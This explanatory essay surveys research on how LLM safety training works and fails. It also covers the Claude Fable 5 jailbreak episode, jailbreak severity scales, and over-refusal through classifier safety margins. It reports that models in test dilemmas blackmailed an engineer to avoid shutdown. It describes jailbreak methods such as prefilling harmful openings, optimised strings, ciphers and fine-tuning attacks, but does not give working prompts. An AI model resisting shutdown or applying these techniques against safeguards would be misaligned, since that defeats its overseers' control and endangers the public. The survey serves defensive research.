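*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training at the time mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers. The paper studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that are now old. Each came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a released version with safety training.

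The trained Llama model began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Forcing the base Llama model to begin with a refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to as little as 2.1 per cent. The base Gemma model's rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. People who open with an apology and a refusal seldom go on to give instructions, and the base models had already learned this pattern from ordinary text. A model could therefore do well on ordinary safety tests even if safety training had taught it little more than to begin with a refusal.

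To find out whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained and base versions differed at each point in an answer. They gave both versions the same harmful request and the first part of the same harmful answer, then compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to each possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence at a position = sum, over all possible next tokens, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

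Here p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. If p and q are equal for every token, the divergence is zero.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that continues the harmful answer. At the first position, the trained model gives them probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent, and the base model gives them 10 and 90 per cent. The divergence is about 2.2. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the trained model's probabilities are 12 and 88 per cent and the base model's are still 10 and 90, so the divergence is only about 0.002. Training has changed how this model starts an answer far more than how it continues one. In the real models, divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later.

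The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. In supervised training, a model imitates answers written by people, and people don't write answers that start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for answers it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

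The weakness shows when something gets the model past its first words. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model went on to give harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 per cent. Such a weakness could easily produce broad jailbreaks, because an opening that commits the model to helping can come before an answer on any subject. The researchers pooled the results for all 11 kinds of harm, so the study doesn't test this directly.

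The team then trained the Llama model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight after the request, and the other half to break off and refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's usual answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 330 requests.

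| Type of attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing the settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less helpful. Judges preferred its answers to those of a reference model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent.

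The training examples contained only interrupted harmful answers, yet the training also helped against the other two kinds of attack. This generalisation is weakest for optimised strings, which can suppress the model's refusal direction and so may do more than change the opening words.

Attacks that retrain the model give better evidence that the opening words matter. Six small updates on harmful examples raised the trained Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and changed its behaviour most at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of retraining but strongly limited how much the model's behaviour could change at the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the limit. Protecting those few tokens preserved most of the refusals, which suggests that safety training had not changed the whole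 answer.

More recent training methods have an effect that lasts further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with one that trains in stages. Average suppression of the tokens in unsafe answers, measured between positions 20 and 100, was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models also resisted supplied openings better. But the unsafe answers came from the same kind of data as the training, so the result does not show that the effect extends to other subjects.

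Refusals that last could still help with jailbreaks that disguise the request, because the answer usually has to state the dangerous content at some point even if the question hides it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harm became easier to detect as a harmful answer continued. The signals were much clearer at an inserted copy of the special marker that normally opens the model's turn than at the answer's own tokens. A model may therefore detect that its answer has become harmful without having learned to act on it. If training could teach the model to stop when it detects harm, it might block some narrow jailbreaks as well as broad ones, except where the answer is also disguised.

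### Teaching a model to reason over a written policy

A model whose refusals last still has to learn which requests to refuse. In most safety training, developers write a policy, use it to label or rate examples, and train the model on the results without showing it the policy, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes data and produces poorly placed boundaries between what a model refuses and what it answers. It also attributes some failures to models having to respond to difficult cases without time to think.

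Deliberative alignment teaches the model the safety policy itself. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions and collects responses whose reasoning refers to that text. It then removes the policy from the instructions and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, which are scored by a second model that is given the policy.

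In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police in a simple cipher and adds instructions meant to stop the model, o1, from refusing. The model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, considers the policy and refuses. It seems to respond to the meaning of the request, because the text it received contained none of the usual alarming words.

OpenAI compared o1 with three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on known jailbreaks and on *XSTest*'s harmless questions. o1 struck a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which suggests that it was better at telling them apart and not just more cautious. OpenAI also reports "strong generalization" to situations unlike those in training, but its summary doesn't separate unfamiliar disguises from unfamiliar subjects. A model could learn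 to recognise harmful requests written in a new cipher without getting any better at judging a subject that its policy doesn't mention.

The unfamiliar jailbreaks in these tests also favoured o1, because their designers had aimed them at models without this training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points this out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, and notes that attackers might find new ones that exploit o1's reasoning. OpenAI's later results support this concern. It still trains its models to work through written policies, yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused few of OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused nearly all of them, but the prompts predate that model, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks designed for it.

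Mowshowitz also makes the more basic objection that careful reasoning only makes a model better at doing the wrong thing if it doesn't share the aims behind its rules, or if the rules are wrong. Deliberative alignment helps a model that already has the right aims avoid mistakes in applying the rules. For jailbreaks, this matters most where the policy has a gap, because a model that understood the policy's purpose might refuse a request there even though the text gives no reason to.

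Learning to reason about safety also doesn't erase what a model learned before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models to imitate the safety reasoning of seven reasoning models. Larger and safer teachers did not consistently produce safer students. They also asked each trained model to answer every harmful request eight times. For a substantial share of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The models had learned to refuse those requests often but not reliably, which gives an attacker a reason to keep trying.

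When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, its activations were closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, from the eight answers, the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. On three sets of harmful requests, this cut attack success by an average of 28 to 35 per cent, and a similar benefit remained after reinforcement learning. This selection method also lowered scores on two general tests by 7.6 and 11.4 per cent. The models tested had between 500 million and 14 billion parameters and copied other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's models learned from their own. Behaviour from before safety training may therefore be less persistent in o1 and its successors.

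### When more reasoning helps

If a model reasons its way to a refusal, giving it more time to reason should make it harder to fool. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let the models use more computing power for reasoning, without training them against the attacks or telling them what form an attack would take. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning helps against unfamiliar attacks, because the improvement can't have come from training on them. In some important cases, however, more reasoning did not help.

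*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that the benefit of longer reasoning extends to smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only if attackers see just the final answer. When attackers could also read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is likely because a model may write out harmful details while deciding whether to share them, and a longer chain of thought gives it more chances to do that. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the reasoning is not a complete solution, since some attacks extract it and some models use tools while they reason.

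More reasoning can also make a model more likely to comply, as when the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* invented innocent explanations for harmful requests. Extra reasoning helps a model to recognise a disguised harmful request, but it helps much less if the model has already identified the request as harmful and uses the reasoning to justify complying.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

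Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still trained models to decide whether to comply or refuse. For dual-use subjects, that decision often depends on the user's purpose, which the model can't verify. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the approach for GPT-5. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical information about pyrotechnics, one in neutral language and one that sounds slightly more suspicious. The earlier model o3 answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other outright. It reasoned about both prompts, but based each decision on the user's apparent intent rather than the danger of the information.

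Safe-completion training asks instead how dangerous the answer would be. The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without the details that would make it dangerous, and declining while suggesting something safer. During reinforcement learning, one score measures how helpful the answer is and another how well it complies with the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

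reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points the user to proper training might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore does best by giving as much help as it safely can. Less serious violations lower the safety score by less, so the training also teaches the model that some mistakes are worse than others.

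Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

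Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions about 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30 per cent. Most of the gain in the controlled test was therefore in helpfulness, and GPT-5's larger safety gains over o3 are probably due partly to its greater ability.

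Safe-completion training suits one cause of narrow jailbreaks particularly well. An attack that makes a request for dangerous chemistry look like routine professional work changes the apparent purpose of the request but not what the answer would enable. A model that judges its answer should be harder to fool in this way. But on 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion version of the smaller model was no safer than the version with refusal training, though it was more helpful.

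These tests also used prompts from ordinary users, not attacks designed to defeat the new training. They show that the method handles unclear intent better, but not how well it resists someone trying to make the model misjudge its own answer. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as crime or privacy, with its own written policy. The model may learn something general about danger from these policies, but a developer can't assume that it will apply them correctly to a subject none of them covers.

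Judging the answer can be combined with refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative answers, but its own method doesn't change which requests a model refuses. It adjusts the model's activations so that refusals include an explanation and alternatives. That would make refusals more useful but wouldn't extend them to more subjects.

### What ethical advice taught Claude

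Research on a different kind of misbehaviour offers the clearest comparison between training on the right actions and training on the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how the company's models behaved as agents in fictional dilemmas. A model might learn, for example, that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him to prevent this. The three main tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

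The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptations very like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new examples in which the AI also explained the values behind its choice. In a third approach, the AI advised users who faced dilemmas themselves, such as someone who could reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight.

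| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also carried over better. Anthropic's separate automated audit checks for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the three tests. The model trained on advice did best overall in this audit, while training on similar dilemmas did not improve the results. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it removes the behaviour that testers are looking for and leaves much of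 the underlying problem.

The last step in preparing the examples was to have Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the reasons in the examples therefore mattered more than the advice-giving setting. In another experiment, training on stories and other documents about AIs acting on good principles cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

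More varied training data also helped. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted of plain conversations, while in the tests the model used software tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, the model's behaviour on the tests improved faster, even though it never needed to use those tools in training. The researchers think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This resembles the mismatched generalisation behind some jailbreaks.

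The study concerns misconduct by the model itself, so it bears on jailbreaks only by analogy. Nobody in these tests searched for the scenario most likely to make Claude fail, so training that lowers the average rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 1 per cent may leave rare weaknesses that a determined attacker could find and reuse. A model that resorts to blackmail also recognises what it is doing, whereas a model that answers a disguised request may not have recognised the harm, and better values won't help it do so. The analogy is closer for jailbreaks that work after the model has recognised the harm, because the model then has to act on that recognition.

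Kutasov and colleagues treat a specific jailbreak as a narrow problem and consider it sensible to train directly on examples of it. That is reasonable if the jailbreak exploits an isolated gap. If it is one example of a general weakness, direct training could repeat the failure they describe, where the known jailbreak stops working but related ones still work.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since given a less hopeful assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since training on similar dilemmas itself generalised poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues found their better methods by comparing many sets of examples on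 a few kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in older and smaller Claude models. Their results show that safety training can carry over to very different situations, but the interpretability team's assessment is a reason to doubt that it usually does, even at the company that published those results.

### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the data a model first learns from. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

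The researchers' filter first checked documents against a list of keywords. One version removed any document that contained at least two of them, while a milder version sent those documents to a trained classifier that judged their content. Keyword lists work badly on users' requests, but their mistakes matter less when filtering training data, because a model that misses some harmless documents can learn the same things from others. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

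The protection also lasted when the researchers tried to undo it. A few hundred steps of further training can usually reverse the safeguards that developers add to a finished model. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not a large amount for a capable attacker, though collecting suitable text could be expensive.

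The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's activations when it processes harmful material, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering training data seems to stop a model from learning particular facts, but not from behaving harmfully. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts. A model needs no precise knowledge to be willing to help with harmful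 requests, and it may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Data filtering therefore changes the result of a jailbreak without making refusals more general. A filtered model might comply just as often as before with requests for help with biological weapons, fraud or malware, but give little useful information about the weapons. A tester who counted only useful answers would conclude that the jailbreak failed in biology, just as if an external classifier had blocked it. The developer would also need a separate filter for each subject, and cyber misuse would probably be the hardest to filter because attackers use much of the same knowledge as ordinary programmers.

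Results are more mixed for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to study and design molecules. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of open ones rely on data filtering to prevent misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training can quickly restore the filtered knowledge in some cases, and that useful signals about dangerous biology may remain in a filtered model's activations. Related organisms share much of their biology, so a model trained on the remaining harmless sequences may be able to infer part of what the filter removed.

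In October 2026, AISI assessed such filtering in open protein models and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Selective means that the filter mostly spares the model's legitimate abilities. Filtering did withstand fine-tuning in the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, but a developer can't assume that it will do so in other kinds of model.

Permanent removal also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. A vetted vaccine researcher could then use a version with the biology module, while the public used one without it. Access to dangerous help would depend on a check of the user's identity instead of the model's reading of a prompt, but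 the developer would still have to decide in advance which subjects to isolate.

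## How much does a narrow jailbreak matter?

No training or filtering method stops every jailbreak, so developers and governments have to decide which ones need an urgent response. In June 2026 they disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that fully removed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would therefore have given anyone access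 to those abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

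An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. that day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, without giving further details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said in its statement on the suspension that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

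Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the company and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

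### Why the two sides disagreed

The government treated the jailbreak as a security risk. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a jailbreak of this model deserved a faster response than the same jailbreak of a weaker model, even if the first answers it produced were modest. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

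Export controls were a poor remedy, though, because they restrict who may use a model without changing how it responds to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the technique would have kept working for every American user.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

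Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, largely agreed after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. She said the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders will not keep up with attackers unless AI models can help them with such questions.

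Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers did little harm, but much weaker evidence about the technique itself. Any capable model may find an easy flaw, so the technique's risk depends on whether the same prompting would have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The government's case has a similar gap, since the officials and sources Axios quotes give no example of the technique going further.

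### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had only reached behaviour that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

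A simplified example shows how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each request is harmful, and a jailbreak makes requests look more innocent, lowering the log-odds of every estimate by 2. The last two columns show whether the classifier still blocks each request with a threshold of 50 per cent or 10 per cent.

| Request | Estimate without jailbreak | Estimate with jailbreak | Still blocked at 50%? | Still blocked at 10%? |
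|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless | 20% | 3% | No | No |
| Probably harmful | 80% | 35% | No | Yes |
| Clearly harmful | 99% | 93% | Yes | Yes |

The jailbreak gets a probably harmful request through at the 50 per cent threshold, but at the 10 per cent threshold it gets only the probably harmless request through. A jailbreak that lowered the log-odds by 7 would get all three through at either threshold. The lower threshold therefore makes weak jailbreaks less dangerous but does little against one that makes a harmful request look entirely innocent.

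Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour beyond it, but not the core harmful behaviour that the classifiers are meant to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and knew of no universal one.

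This classification combines how harmful the unlocked behaviour is with how much of it a jailbreak unlocks. It has no category for a jailbreak that is broad but nearly harmless, such as one that works on hundreds of different tasks, all inside the safety margin.

Whether Amazon's jailbreak was minor depends on the standard. In its detailed published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk work, much of which falls in the safety margin. It classed developing exploits as high-risk work, which it intended to block. The demonstration code that Fable 5 wrote in one case arguably belongs in the high-risk group. Calling the jailbreak minor therefore relies on the evidence that weaker models could also write this code, rather than on the type of work.

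Some public claims about Fable 5 may have been about the model's own refusals rather than its classifiers. A jailbreaker known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass, but according to VPN Central, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone got past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

### What blocking one technique proves

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

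That second claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that detects one prompt will usually detect a near-copy, and repeated attempts may draw attention to an account. Still, the block rate per attempt overstates how well a system resists a persistent attacker.

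The figure also covers only the technique that the classifier was trained to stop. Close variants may fail too, as most did in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but Anthropic gives no figure for how well variants work on Fable 5. An unrelated technique could exploit a different weakness.

Tests that use many techniques provide better evidence about unknown jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, reported no universal jailbreak of the model. However, FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests. A jailbreak like Amazon's, which mainly got the model to find vulnerabilities, could have worked every time and still fallen far below that threshold. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how many narrow jailbreaks remain.

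A count of zero doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks that the testers didn't try, either. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero in FAR.AI's study, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article, runs FAR.AI.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier added, because both versions received the same description.

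Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how much more often. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. If Moussouris is right that Amazon's researchers asked the same questions defenders ask, some increase in false alarms was almost inevitable, because a classifier that blocks those questions will block them for defenders too. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier, as it did in August with the biology classifier, which had also started with a wide safety margin.

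Fixing a narrow jailbreak can do more harm than leaving it alone if the answers it unlocks are available elsewhere and the fix makes the model refuse legitimate requests. The fix may still be justified if the same technique can be adapted to more dangerous subjects, so a developer needs to know what else a jailbreak could work on before deciding how strongly to respond.

### One answer or a whole plan

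The main argument for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks is that serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone attacking a company's network has to find a way in, extend their access and avoid detection, among other things. A jailbreak that helps with only one of these leaves the attacker to do the rest. Sharma and colleagues defined universal jailbreaks with this in mind.

The strength of this argument depends on what the attacker can already do. A hypothetical plan has five steps, all of which must succeed. Without help, a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each step, while an expert has a 90 per cent chance on each of the first four and a 5 per cent chance on the fifth. A jailbreak raises the chance to 90 per cent on any step it covers, and the narrow one covers only the fifth.

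| Attacker | No jailbreak | Narrow jailbreak | Broad jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.03% | 0.14% | 59% |
| Expert missing one step | 3.3% | 59% | 59% |

The broad jailbreak helps the novice enormously and the narrow one barely helps, but both are equally useful to the expert. The numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A developer that worries mainly about novices should give most weight to how many subjects a jailbreak works on. One that worries about skilled criminals or hostile governments should ask whether a jailbreak supplies something they lack, even if it does little else.

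The kind of harm also matters, because one narrow answer is more likely to be enough in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker who learns of a newly found flaw in widely used software can use it against many targets without asking the model anything more. A person trying to produce a biological weapon is more likely to run into unexpected problems and come back with further questions, as OpenAI assumes when it monitors whole accounts.

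Attackers can also collect narrow jailbreaks and use a different one for each step of a task. This takes more work than using a single broad one and gives the developer more chances to notice. But it means the danger of a narrow jailbreak depends partly on which others are in circulation.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI needs an equivalent for the same reason software did. If a type of security problem will never be completely solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

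In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools can already do the same |
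| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI | The user needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find | The technique took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

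Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. Capability gain therefore falls if the jailbroken model produces many wrong results and only an expert could pick out the right ones. A jailbreak might be very hard to operate and still help an expert hacker a great deal, or be easy to operate and help very little.

The scores for the four criteria add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

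Two rules limit how much breadth can affect the result. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however many tasks it works on. Assessors can also raise the provisional level, but not lower it. They may raise it if a single output is severe enough, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with others. By contrast, 0DIN's score rewards breadth directly and has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

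Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. Anthropic treats the jailbreak as severe. In a third case, someone does the same with a present-day model. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

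A jailbreak that could only get a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability would score zero for breadth, but it could have done immense damage in 2021, before the flaw was public. The same jailbreak would matter much less today because attackers can learn about the flaw elsewhere. One that finds a thousand well-known flaws is far broader, yet it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Breadth multiplies the help a jailbreak provides, so it matters little when that help is close to nothing, and a narrow jailbreak can matter a great deal when the help is substantial.

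The example also implies that a jailbreak becomes less severe over time even if nobody fixes it. As cheaper and less guarded models become more capable, the jailbreak gives attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere.

If Anthropic's tests of Amazon's jailbreak are right, the jailbreak's capability gain was zero and it would have scored CJS-0 on the scale. An official who believed the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities would have scored it much higher. A shared scale wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, but both sides would have seen that it was about capability gain, which they could have tested by trying the technique on harder problems.

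The scale is a limited measure of retargetability because its breadth criterion counts only tasks within cybersecurity. A jailbreak that also works on chemical weapons scores no higher for breadth than one that works only on cyberattacks. Even if the scale covered other domains, comparing capability gain across them would be difficult, because testers can run another model to check whether it finds the same software flaw, but they can't safely check whether its instructions for a weapon would work.

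### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

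These correspond closely to three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum also treats breadth as only one part of severity. The clearest change is who is proposing the standard. Anthropic wrote its draft just after a dispute over its own model and did not name OpenAI as a partner. Anthropic's main competitors also belong to the Forum, so the Forum's framework has a better chance of becoming a common standard.

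Even if developers agreed on criteria, they would still have to settle what counts as an existing tool, how many tasks a jailbreak must work on to count as broad, and who does the scoring before they could agree on ratings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic and its partners have begun work that includes finding a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", a term testers currently use in several ways.

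### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

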